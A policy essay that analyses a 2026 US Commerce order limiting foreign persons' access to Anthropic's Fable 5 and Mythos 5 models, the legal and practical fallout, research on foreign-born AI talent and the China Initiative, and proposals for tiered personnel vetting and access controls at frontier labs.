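Lutnick cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an EAR provision for "is-informed" letters, which Commerce can use when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

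The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about those services. But it knows of no precedent for requiring a license for every foreign person on such grounds. A rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence does not obviously justify restricting a Canadian customer or a British engineer.

Commerce also had to treat using a model as receiving an export. Its export bureau had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked it.

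*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, considers the possible objection that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. It compares the model's answers to compiled object code, which the deemed-export rule exempts even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to source code. If laborious extraction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one.

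The essay makes an exception for employees who work directly with the weights, because giving them access probably does release technology. Commerce's authority was therefore most doubtful over ordinary customers and strongest over the few people who could copy the weights. An order limited to those employees would avoid the dispute about remote access, but it would still face the objection that the rule names particular countries.

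Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on that argument. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

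### Whether it covered green-card holders

Accounts differed on whom the order covered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) referred to "any foreign national." Fortune (2026) described the affected staff as non-citizens. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, Dean Ball, a former White House official, told users to expect "to have to prove your citizenship." Under any of these descriptions, a green-card holder would have lost access.

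However, Lutnick's letter used the term "foreign person," which the EAR defines, and Harvard Law Review reads the letter using that definition. Under that definition, green-card holders, including Chinese nationals, are not foreign persons, so the order did not cover them. It did require a license for people on work visas from every country, including Britain. The order would not have applied to Alfozan if he had worked at Anthropic instead of OpenAI.

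Outsiders could not check this until Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Anthropic has not publicly explained how it classified its employees in the meantime. A cautious company facing criminal penalties might well have kept green-card holders away from the models until its lawyers had reviewed the letter.

### Why Anthropic shut off the models for everyone

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, and HSF Kramer reports that it had 90 minutes to comply. The company wrote that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time," so it disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. At Anthropic's request, Amazon's cloud service also cut off access to the models in every region.

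More time would have helped only partly. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had never shown the company a passport. If 100 million foreign persons tried to use the model and an identity check wrongly admitted one in 1,000, it would let in 100,000 people, and each admission could be an unlicensed export. Determined adversaries would also try to defeat the check, as the fraudulent accounts in the alleged distillation campaigns suggest.

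Business customers are even harder to screen, because a company may connect its own software to Claude and send requests on behalf of thousands of employees and clients. Anthropic sees the company's account but not the people using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on their users' nationality. The order could thus have led banks, hospitals and law firms that had never handled export-controlled technology to screen users by nationality.

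Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer thought this was "presumably" an effort to comply, and Gizmodo reported speculation that the company might reopen the models only to people who proved their citizenship. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar denied a connection, according to The State of AI. He said the identity checks in the June 17 update were for a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged for possible violations, and who could verify their identity as part of an appeal. His explanation is plausible despite the timing, because checks on that scale could not have enforced a nationality rule across the whole service.

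Screening employees is much easier than screening customers. Anthropic's *Employee Candidate Privacy Notice* (2025), which covers applicants in Britain, the European Union and Switzerland, already listed country of birth, citizenship, passports and visa details among the information the company collects. U.S. employers must also check that new hires are legally allowed to work. The Justice Department advises companies to keep this check separate from export-control checks, so these records were not necessarily ready for use in an export decision. But a company can sort a few thousand employees by immigration status in days or weeks, whereas sorting its customers would require a new identification system.

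### What happened to the employees' work

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to both models, according to Just Security. Albergotti (2026) reports in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that many of the company's staff are foreign nationals, but neither source gives a number. The order named only these two models, so the employees could still use Anthropic's others.

The restriction also made the repair harder, because until June 26 a foreign engineer who worked on safeguards could not lawfully test a fix on either model without a license. Commerce had issued the order because of a flaw in the safeguards, and the order excluded some of the people who might have corrected that flaw. Anthropic still produced the new classifier within about two weeks. It has not said whether the order delayed the work, or by how much.

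NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, reports that many employees still did not know the reason for the order nearly a week after it was issued. Managers' explanations had changed during that time. Some employees first heard that foreign companies could get access, and others later heard about a serious security vulnerability.

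### The partial reopening

On June 26, Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place for another four days.

The letter therefore allowed a foreign engineer at Anthropic to use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. This makes little sense as protection against theft or misuse by that engineer. It makes more sense as a way to return a cybersecurity tool to organizations the government trusted while officials finished discussing the public version.

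Commerce had also stopped asking about individual nationality, so a listed organization's foreign employees qualified along with its American ones. The government took a similar approach to OpenAI that month, asking it to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved organizations. The June 26 letter again exempted lab employees from licensing, as the abandoned AI diffusion rule had.

An approved organization can still employ a spy, and a Chinese intelligence service could try to recruit someone at one of the listed companies. But a lab can apply a list of organizations because it knows which companies hold its accounts. The organizations then have to control access inside their own networks.

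### Eighteen days as an experiment

The shutdown provides almost no evidence about espionage. Suppose that, without any nationality rule, spies would steal a lab's weights once every five years on average. The expected number of thefts in 18 days is

0.2 × 18/365 ≈ 0.01

Without the rule, the chance of no theft in that period was about 99 percent. Even a rule that stopped every theft would have prevented only about 0.01 thefts on average, so the absence of a known theft provides almost no evidence about whether the rule worked.

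Anthropic also had no comparison group, because it shut off the models for American customers too. The effects of the nationality rule therefore cannot be separated from those of the general shutdown. A useful trial would have to leave customers' access unchanged and run for years, and no company would volunteer for it.

Resignations would be equally hard to interpret. Few people leave a job within 18 days of a restriction that their employer is trying to reverse. Employees on work visas often need a new sponsor before they can move, and Anthropic had recently filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which gave employees with shares a reason to stay. Any effect of the order on careers is more likely to appear in later decisions by people who had not yet joined a U.S. lab.

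The harm to customers is clearer. The two-week loss of Fable 5 affected people far beyond the group the government had named, and HSF Kramer warns foreign businesses to plan for suddenly losing access to American models. Most of this disruption came from applying the rule to customers at 90 minutes' notice. A rule that covered only employees and gave time to prepare would have caused less disruption.

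### Reports of a wider bar

Just Security cites a report by The Information that administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at U.S. labs from frontier models. After companies objected, the idea stayed out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on June 2. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* describes how fears of a crackdown on foreign AI talent spread to other labs after the Anthropic letter. The claim about the officials rests on one outlet's reporting, and the government has published no such proposal.

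A bar on foreign staff would have been more practical than the June 12 order, because labs can verify their employees' status. It would also have affected the people who build the models more directly, and it could have lasted long enough for them to leave. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter instead offered AI companies government help with vetting individual employees.

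## Studies of talent loss

Under a bar on foreign employees, a lab would lose the work of the people it excluded, and probably that of others who resigned or never applied. The size of the loss depends on how many staff are foreign nationals and on how they and their colleagues react. Most research on both questions covers people who publish papers, because frontier labs do not release figures on their employees' citizenship.

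### Foreign-born and foreign-educated researchers

*Voices of Innovation*, a study by the Georgetown University research center CSET, found that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated, a figure that is now widely quoted. CSET listed the 100 researchers at U.S. institutions with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a measure that rewards having many well-cited papers. The lists overlapped, leaving 217 people. Fifty of them came from China, 14 from India and 10 from the United Kingdom.

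This group differs from the staff of a frontier lab. About 74 percent worked mainly at universities, and most were late in their careers or retired by 2022. CSET also counted anyone with a foreign degree, so an American who earned a doctorate at Oxford could be among the 70 percent. CSET had no data on citizenship or visas.

*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by MacroPolo, the former in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, sampled authors of papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It took the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. It found that 47 percent of authors worldwide in 2022, including those who never left China, had first degrees from China. Among authors at U.S. institutions, the share was 38 percent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The lower figure is the relevant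 one for a rule that applies to American employers.

The country where someone took their first degree is an imperfect guide to their origin. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on the core technology of OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China and finished high school in Nanjing, but MacroPolo's method would count him as American because he took his first degree at Berkeley.

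Two newer studies applied MacroPolo's method to the 2025 conference. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, found that 57 percent of the more than 10,000 authors it covered had first degrees from China and 13 percent from the United States. Among those working in the United States, the Chinese-educated share had risen by four percentage points since 2022, which implies about 42 percent. The Economist, using a random sample of 600 papers, put that share at roughly 35 percent. The two studies used different samples and may have treated authors with missing education records differently. By either estimate, U.S. institutions rely on Chinese-educated authors about as much as on American-educated ones, or more.

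Just Security cites a much higher figure, crediting MacroPolo with finding that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers work at U.S. institutions. The number appears in *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, an unsigned page on a website that uses MacroPolo's name. MacroPolo closed in 2025 and said in its closure notice that it would produce no new work. The page also puts the share of top researchers educated in China at 38 percent, while the same website's homepage, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, puts it at 47 percent.

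The 72 percent figure cannot be right if Carnegie's data are even roughly correct, because Carnegie found that 69 percent of China-educated authors work in China. Its other figures allow an estimate of the share in the United States. American institutions employ 34 percent of all authors, and about 42 percent of those have Chinese first degrees:

0.34 × 0.42 ≈ 0.14 of all authors

Of all authors, 57 percent were educated in China, and 14 percent were educated in China and work in the United States. About a quarter of China-educated authors therefore work in the United States, rather than nearly three-quarters.

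Less information is available about the labs themselves. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list included marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers may be higher. According to a leaked list, half of the researchers announced in June 2025 for Meta's "superintelligence lab" were from China.

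### How many are noncitizens

None of these figures measures how many people a nationality rule would exclude. Export rules do not restrict naturalized citizens or green-card holders, and a researcher who came from China in 2005 may well be either by now. CSET reports that about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top American AI doctoral programs planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship when eligible.

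He and Eckhardt of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, estimate that people on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, make up 4.3 percent of the U.S. AI workforce. This is the closest thing to a count of noncitizens, but it excludes the H-1B visas that universities can obtain without a cap and every other kind of visa. The size of the workforce is also uncertain, with estimates ranging from about 50,000 to 200,000 jobs. Many of those jobs are at ordinary companies that apply AI, so the share at a frontier lab could be several times higher.

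| Share | Among whom | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (CSET) | 217 leading researchers at U.S. institutions, 2010–2021 | Born or educated abroad |
| 47% (MacroPolo) | NeurIPS authors worldwide, 2022 | First degree from China |
| 38% (MacroPolo data, via KrASIA) | NeurIPS authors at U.S. institutions, 2022 | First degree from China |
| About 42% (implied by Carnegie Endowment) | NeurIPS authors at U.S. institutions, 2025 | First degree from China |
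| About 35% (The Economist) | NeurIPS authors at U.S. institutions, 2025 | First degree from China |
| 15% (The Economist) | 483 contributors to GPT-5 | Any degree from China |
| 4.3% (He and Eckhardt) | U.S. AI workforce | H-1B visa |

Estimating how many researchers a rule would exclude from data on where they were educated requires multiplying by the share who lack a green card. Suppose 40 percent of a lab's researchers came from China. If half of that group were still on visas, a rule based on the export-law definition of a foreign person would exclude 20 percent of the lab's researchers. If a fifth were, it would exclude 8 percent. A rule that required citizenship would exclude more.

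Immigration law makes the first case more likely for Chinese and Indian staff than for others. It generally limits people born in any one country to 7 percent of employment-based green cards each year, so applicants born in China and India wait longest. A German and a Chinese engineer who join a lab on the same day and apply for green cards as soon as they can may therefore have different export-control status several years later.

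### The China Initiative

The China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the closest precedent for studying how scientists react to suspicion. Its stated target was economic espionage linked to China, but prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese funding or positions from American grant agencies. The program did not bar anyone from a job, but it led many scientists of Chinese origin to believe that their background put them at risk.

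For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent said they now avoided applying for them.

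Scientists who say they have thought about leaving may never leave, though. The survey also took place soon after several widely reported arrests, it had no earlier round for comparison, and frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer. Xie and colleagues therefore also tracked departures through the addresses scientists gave on their papers. The number of scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share of leavers who went to China or Hong Kong grew from 48 to 67 percent. Part of the increase in departures must be due to growth in the number of such scientists working in the United States. Some of it may also be due to the pandemic or better jobs in China.

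Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) used a comparison group to address some of these problems. They studied investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which from 2018 asked universities about scientists' undisclosed foreign ties. Their data cover more than 113,000 U.S. scientists and the papers they published from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had worked with co-authors in China with those who had worked with co-authors in other countries. Both groups experienced the same pandemic and changes in American funding, so a gap that opened after 2018 is more likely to be due to the tensions with China.

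The scientists with Chinese co-authors became less productive relative to the others, and the gap was wider when the papers were weighted by their impact. But the comparison is based on collaboration rather than citizenship, so the affected group includes a native-born American with a co-author in Shanghai and excludes a Chinese citizen whose foreign co-authors were all French. Some of the loss may also have come from projects that ended when a partner in China withdrew.

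Another study, *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), is more informative about recruitment. Using CVs and publication records, it estimates that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral program between 2016 and 2019. Those who did attend became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Together these changes reduce the supply by about 19 percent:

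1 − (0.84 × 0.96) ≈ 0.19

Most of that loss is people who never came to the United States. Many of them chose other English-speaking countries over China, so American labs lost potential employees without Chinese rivals gaining them. The study also estimates that anti-Chinese sentiment lowered the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 percent. The China Initiative began in the same period as new visa restrictions and a trade war, so none of these estimates isolates the effect of prosecutions.

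### The researchers who stayed

Most Chinese AI researchers who were already in the United States stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 conference sample who had first degrees from China and were then working or studying at U.S. institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at U.S. institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

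On average, a little under 2 percent of the sample left for China each year. With a sample of 100, the true share who left for China over the whole period could plausibly be from 5 to 17 percent. Even 17 percent is far below the 61 percent of professors who told Xie and colleagues that they had considered leaving.

Sheehan and Zhuang's count has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have left if relations had been better. Their overall retention rate is close to the long-run rate of about 90 percent for Chinese researchers who came for doctorates. The count also includes people who had time to get green cards, buy houses and start families before 2025. Everyone who stayed did so under a system that let them work on the best models, and a rule that took this work away would remove one of the main reasons to stay.

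Of the ten who went to China, two founded startups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI after finishing a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Moonshot now publishes the strongest open-weight model. So even a low departure rate can mean a large loss, although there is no evidence that security rules or suspicion caused Yang to leave.

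The Economist reported that the share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's findings because they followed the same people over time, while The Economist compared two different sets of authors, the later of which includes many who graduated after the tensions began. Carnegie also found that the share of China-educated authors who work in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. American employers are thus keeping the Chinese researchers they have but attracting a smaller share of the next generation.

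### China's efforts to recruit and keep researchers

China has tried for years to bring its scientists home. *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese research institute RIETI, traces the national strategy to the Thousand Talents Plan of 2008. Cities added their own schemes, such as Shenzhen's Peacock Plan. A newer national program, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist.

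Such a salary would not tempt many engineers at a frontier lab, but private companies pay more. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma, who co-wrote Carnegie's study, calls pay at Chinese AI companies "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. A Chinese researcher who loses access at an American lab therefore has a realistic alternative in China, which would have been rare ten years ago.

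China has had less success recruiting foreigners, despite introducing a visa for scientists and offering lucrative grants. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that 30 researchers from China work in the United States for each American working in China. The figure comes from Carnegie, which put it at 46 to one in 2022. The ratio compares people educated in one country and working in the other, so it does not measure how many Chinese researchers go home.

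China also relies less on foreign training than it once did. The Hoover Institution (2026) examined 356 researchers credited on seven papers by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, and found that more than half had never worked or studied outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned, though this partly reflects the sample, since researchers who stayed at American labs would be unlikely to appear on DeepSeek papers. The large share with no foreign experience suggests that keeping every Chinese researcher in America would not have prevented DeepSeek's success.

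Beijing has started to restrict its own researchers too. New rules that took effect on September 15, 2026 limit travel abroad for people who break export controls, according to The News International. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that in July, Chinese officials discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offense under national security law. These measures may help China keep researchers, but they could also discourage some who are abroad from returning, because they might have trouble leaving again.

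### From professors to lab staff

The studies of the China Initiative cover university scientists, many of them in medicine and biology. Their reasons to stay or leave differ from those of engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Academics apply for federal grants, unlike staff at private labs, and this is the clearest difference between the two groups. Many China Initiative cases against academics were about what they had disclosed to funding agencies, and a professor could reduce the risk by not applying for federal money. So this part of the measured effect probably doesn't apply to lab staff.

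Lab staff are harder to drive away because many would have to give up stock worth more than a professor earns in a decade. But they can also find other jobs more easily. A tenured professor may have to wait a year for a suitable opening elsewhere, whereas a well-known AI researcher can get several offers in a week, including from labs in London or Toronto. Engineers on work visas, whom an export-style rule would affect most, can't change jobs as easily.

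The policies also differ. A professor who felt watched under the China Initiative could usually continue most of their research, but an engineer whose job is to train a model can do very little without access to it. A nationality rule would therefore be more disruptive for the people it covers than the China Initiative was for most scientists, so the academic studies may understate the loss among them. The studies may overstate the loss among exempt colleagues, because few of them would fear prosecution.

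Sheehan and Zhuang's sample best links the two groups. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked at American companies by 2025, more than half of them at seven of the largest technology firms. But this rate is for ordinary times, and the June 2026 order is too recent for comparable data to exist.

### Qian Xuesen

The most famous American loss of this kind was Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who came from China to study in 1935 and helped start what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He did secret military research during the Second World War while still a Chinese citizen, and he applied for American citizenship in 1949.

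In June 1950 the US government revoked Qian Xuesen's security clearance because it suspected that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. Unable to do much of his work, Qian decided to return to China. Officials then seized his luggage, detained him for about two weeks and prevented him from leaving the country for five years, hoping his knowledge would go out of date. They let him leave in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China. A year later he became head of China's new missile research academy.

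Opponents of nationality screening often cite Qian, who lost his clearance because of an allegation about his own past, not because of a nationality rule. The government had trusted him for years while he was a Chinese citizen. Individual vetting examines allegations like this one, so his case shows that vetting can also lead to a damaging mistake, especially when the evidence is old and the political climate is hostile.

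The damage from the mistake is hard to estimate, because China's missile program also received Soviet missiles and designs in the late 1950s, and Qian might eventually have gone home without any pressure. Still, the government gave a man who had applied for U.S. citizenship a grievance and a reason to work for a rival. Delaying his departure by five years did little to reduce his value to China, which came mainly from his ability to organize and teach a new field. An AI researcher with the same ability would remain valuable long after any particular training method became obsolete.

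### Yao Shunyu

Yao Shunyu, a physicist by training, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left after about a year. He wrote on his personal website that about 40 percent of his reason for leaving was disagreement with the company's statements about China, particularly its use of the phrase "adversarial nation." He thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description. He wrote that his other reasons were more complicated and involved internal information.

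Anthropic had not restricted Yao's access. The policy it announced in September 2025 barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its models. Yao's account suggests that how a lab explains its policies can contribute to a resignation even when the policies do not apply to employees. A rule that did apply to employees would presumably offend more of them.

Yao left Anthropic for Google DeepMind rather than a Chinese competitor. This outcome may be typical when only one company adopts an unpopular policy. If the government imposed the same rule on every American lab, someone in Yao's position would have to leave the country or the field. People sometimes confuse Yao with another researcher with the same name in English, who left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent.

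### What compartments and monitoring cost

Technical access controls can also drive people away and slow their work, so a fair comparison with nationality screening has to count these losses. No published study measures how much compartmentalization delays research at a frontier lab, how much work it causes teams to duplicate, or how many people resign because of it.

The best-documented case is OpenAI. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its security after DeepSeek released a competitive model in January. OpenAI kept some technology on offline computers, required fingerprint scans for certain rooms and blocked outgoing connections unless someone had approved them. It also used "tents," groups of employees cleared to discuss a project. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the tent before discussing the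 model in shared offices.

A person close to OpenAI told the newspaper that the rules were very tight at first, with people given access to everything or nothing. The same person said OpenAI got better over time at giving people the particular information they needed. This suggests some of the disruption is temporary and comes from badly drawn compartments, but the evidence is one anonymous account with no figure for lost time.

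Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote in an essay about his year there that he could not tell people in detail what he was working on and that internal chat systems had different permissions. He also saw about half a dozen software libraries that did similar jobs, and several competing prototypes of the coding product Codex. He attributed this duplication to a culture in which people start projects without asking, and said he left because he wanted to found a company again. Without his explanation, an outsider might have wrongly blamed compartmentalization for both the duplicated work and his resignation.

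Research from other fields gives only rough guidance. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2023) studied about 11,000 American patent applications that the government kept secret during the Second World War. Companies that received secrecy orders shifted their patenting to other fields, and fewer later inventions built on the hidden ones. The orders also seem to have kept the technology out of public view, as intended. But they hid inventions from the outside world, whereas a lab's compartments hide them from colleagues, who may be the people most able to improve them.

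Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples of workers whose employers monitored them electronically. Monitoring slightly increased stress and had no detectable effect on performance. Most of these employers were measuring how hard people worked. Logging access to model weights has a narrower purpose, and researchers may accept it more easily, particularly if it also applies to executives.

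The actual loss is unknown, but a rough calculation can show its possible scale. The invented laboratory has 5,000 employees, including 600 Chinese nationals and 1,400 other foreign nationals. If all 600 Chinese nationals left after a bar, the lab would lose 12 percent of its workforce. If 5 percent of the other foreign nationals also left because they feared being next, it would lose 70 more people, bringing the total to 13.4 percent. Compartments that slowed every employee by 5 percent would lose the lab the work of 250 people, or 5 percent of its workforce. If the lab applied strict compartments only to the 500 people who know a valuable training method, and they worked 20 percent more slowly, it would lose the work of 100 people, or 2 percent.

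On these assumptions, the nationality bar loses several times as many working hours as general compartments, which would have to slow everyone by more than 13 percent to match it. The comparison could go the other way if most barred employees stayed and did useful work on other projects. It also treats all hours as equal. If compartments stop two researchers from combining their ideas, the lab may unknowingly miss a discovery worth far more than the hours they lost.

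Labs could replace these guesses with measurements. A company that introduces compartments one team at a time could compare how long similar experiments take in teams with and without them, and ask people who resign whether the restrictions contributed. Publishing the results, along with those of Anthropic's tests of isolated environments, would provide the first real figures for how much technical controls slow research and contribute to resignations.

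## Proposals that combine vetting with access tiers

Most employees of a frontier lab never need to copy its weights or test its models for information about weapons. Several proposals therefore match the depth of each person's vetting to their access, so a recruiter gets a quick check and an engineer who can move the weights gets a long one. Another, simpler proposal is for labs to hire more citizens.

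### The debate after the OpenAI arrest

In October 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. The next day Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, an investor at Sequoia Capital, argued on X that the industry should focus on hiring U.S. citizens. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), which quotes a Washington Post story, reports that Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft."

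Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had argued nearly the opposite in April. Dwoskin and colleagues report that at an event on Capitol Hill she called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them. She also said that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. If so, a company that hired only Americans would exclude the other half.

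Both sides have interests at stake. Arms-export rules already restrict whom a weapons maker can employ, so a preference for citizens would probably hurt Anduril less than OpenAI, which competes for the researchers Mulligan praised. None of the three is reported to have given figures on how often citizens and foreign nationals steal. Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence at Stanford, expects more cases like Alfozan's and says the spying in Silicon Valley comes from "a variety of countries." That is a reason not to design checks around China alone.

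Faster citizenship would let the government examine researchers whom it cannot clear now, because normally only citizens can hold clearances. But an agent planted by an intelligence service would also become eligible for a clearance sooner.

Much of the disagreement is about how much citizenship reveals about someone after an investigator has looked at their contacts, finances and conduct. If a good investigation finds most of what matters, citizenship adds little information. But a lab in San Francisco can learn much less about the years an applicant spent in Shanghai than about years spent in Chicago. Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted the SL5 standard, list equivalent screening for non-U.S. citizens as an open question. Instead of considering citizenship, a lab could ask how many of an applicant's last ten years it can verify. That rule would favor a Chinese citizen who had spent the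 decade in Boston over an American who had spent it in Shanghai.

Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, want vetting to depend on the harm that a person's access could cause. The SL5 draft takes the same approach. One advantage is that a lab knows much more about what its employees can access than about whom they are loyal to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that includes personnel, hardware, and software security.

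### Technology control plans

Khawam and Schnabel would build the vetting into a technology control plan, a company's written procedure for who may reach export-controlled technology and under what conditions. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades to employ foreign nationals. The Commerce Department's export bureau looks for six elements, which a lab could adapt as follows:

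1. Management commits to the plan. A lab could name an executive with the power to delay a model test until the right people are in the room.
2. The company secures its buildings, including the meeting rooms where staff discuss test results.
3. It secures its information systems, so that people can open only the files they need. A lab would also record what employees ask its models and what the models answer.
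4. It screens people before giving them access, with deeper checks for more sensitive work.
5. It trains them. A tester who gets an unpublished weapon design from a model should know to stop and report it, and not to paste it into a group chat.
6. It evaluates itself, for instance by checking whether people who changed jobs still have their old permissions.

Information security needs the most adaptation. An aircraft company keeps its controlled information in files, so it can log who opens them. An AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file, so Khawam and Schnabel want labs to log prompts and outputs. These logs could deter misuse, help the lab find violations, and show what had happened if the lab reported a violation to the government.

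Such a log would be easy to store. If 950 people each exchanged ten million tokens a day with internal models, mostly through AI agents, the log would grow by about 38 gigabytes a day at four bytes per token. Nobody could read that much, so software would have to select which answers a person should see.

The log would also be worth stealing, because it would collect the most dangerous answers in one place, together with prompts that reveal what researchers are working on. Reviewers would therefore need to be vetted at least as thoroughly as the people they review. Showing a controlled answer to a reviewer who is a foreign person could be a deemed export.

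### The "substantive contacts" test

For screening, Khawam and Schnabel borrow the "substantive contacts" test from section 126.18 of ITAR, the arms-export rules. Approved foreign companies use it to decide whether staff of other nationalities may see American defense articles. The test covers travel, business ties, and continuing contact with the agents or nationals of a country on the denial list. According to the text on FindLaw, the employer must have a written screening plan and keep the records for five years. Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* explains that an employee with substantive contacts counts as a diversion risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

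The contacts test dates from the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), a final rule on employees with other nationalities at companies approved to receive American defense articles. According to the Federal Register (2011), a large American aerospace company asked the department to return to its pre-1999 rules, which required no extra license for these employees, but the department declined. The test was in effect a compromise between no check and a license for each additional nationality.

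The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the section explain that it covers articles a company receives under an export license, agreement or exemption. An American lab that trains its own model has not received that model from an exporter. The lab can copy the test's questions, but employees who pass gain no legal permission by doing so.

A lab would also have to change the list of countries. Saudi Arabia is not one of the eight countries for which the U.S. denies all arms-export licenses, so a literal copy of the test would probably have missed the Saudi ties that prosecutors raised in Alfozan's case. In a podcast interview the month before his arrest, he said that he and other Saudi professionals in Silicon Valley advised organizations in the kingdom, including its social insurance agency, according to a New York Times report quoted on Slashdot. A lab would want to know about such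 advice, though it is not evidence of spying. Asking about work for any foreign government would cover this case as well as allies that spy.

### Sorting a lab of 5,000 people

Federal agencies already assign each national security position to one of three levels according to the damage its holder could do, under the eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*. The table applies the same idea to the invented laboratory of 5,000 employees, and its headcounts are also invented. The three tiers follow Khawam and Schnabel, and many of the duties come from the SL5 draft, which uses five levels.

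| Tier | People | Check | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| General staff | 4,000 | Identity, immigration status and government lists of restricted parties | Released models only; confidentiality agreement |
| Users of unreleased models, including 500 who know a valuable training method | 950 | Review of foreign contacts, outside work and financial ties abroad | Logged prompts and outputs; compartments; duty to report foreign contacts and outside jobs |
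| People who can move weights or disable safeguards | 50 | Detailed questionnaire, interviews with the person and references, finances, continuous vetting | Two-person authorization; egress limits; notice of foreign travel; some restrictions after leaving |

The two proposals differ most in how they would screen general staff. Khawam and Schnabel would check only these employees' status and whether they appear on a restricted list. Thiergart and colleagues would have every employee fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for security clearances, although only the top two of their five levels would require interviews.

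Suppose the checks in the table take 1, 10 and 100 hours per person. Giving everyone at the lab only the check for their tier would take 18,500 hours, or a year's work for about nine investigators. Giving everyone the deepest check would take 250 investigators the same time.

The middle tier may be hard to keep small. If most engineers write code with the newest internal model, the tier could contain 3,000 people instead of 950, and the total would double to about 37,000 hours. The SL5 draft has a similar problem with its top tier. It treats every room with access to the protected network as a secure zone that only people at the highest level may enter unescorted. If hundreds of researchers work in those rooms, the lab will need far more than 50 people at that level, or those 50 will spend much of their time escorting colleagues.

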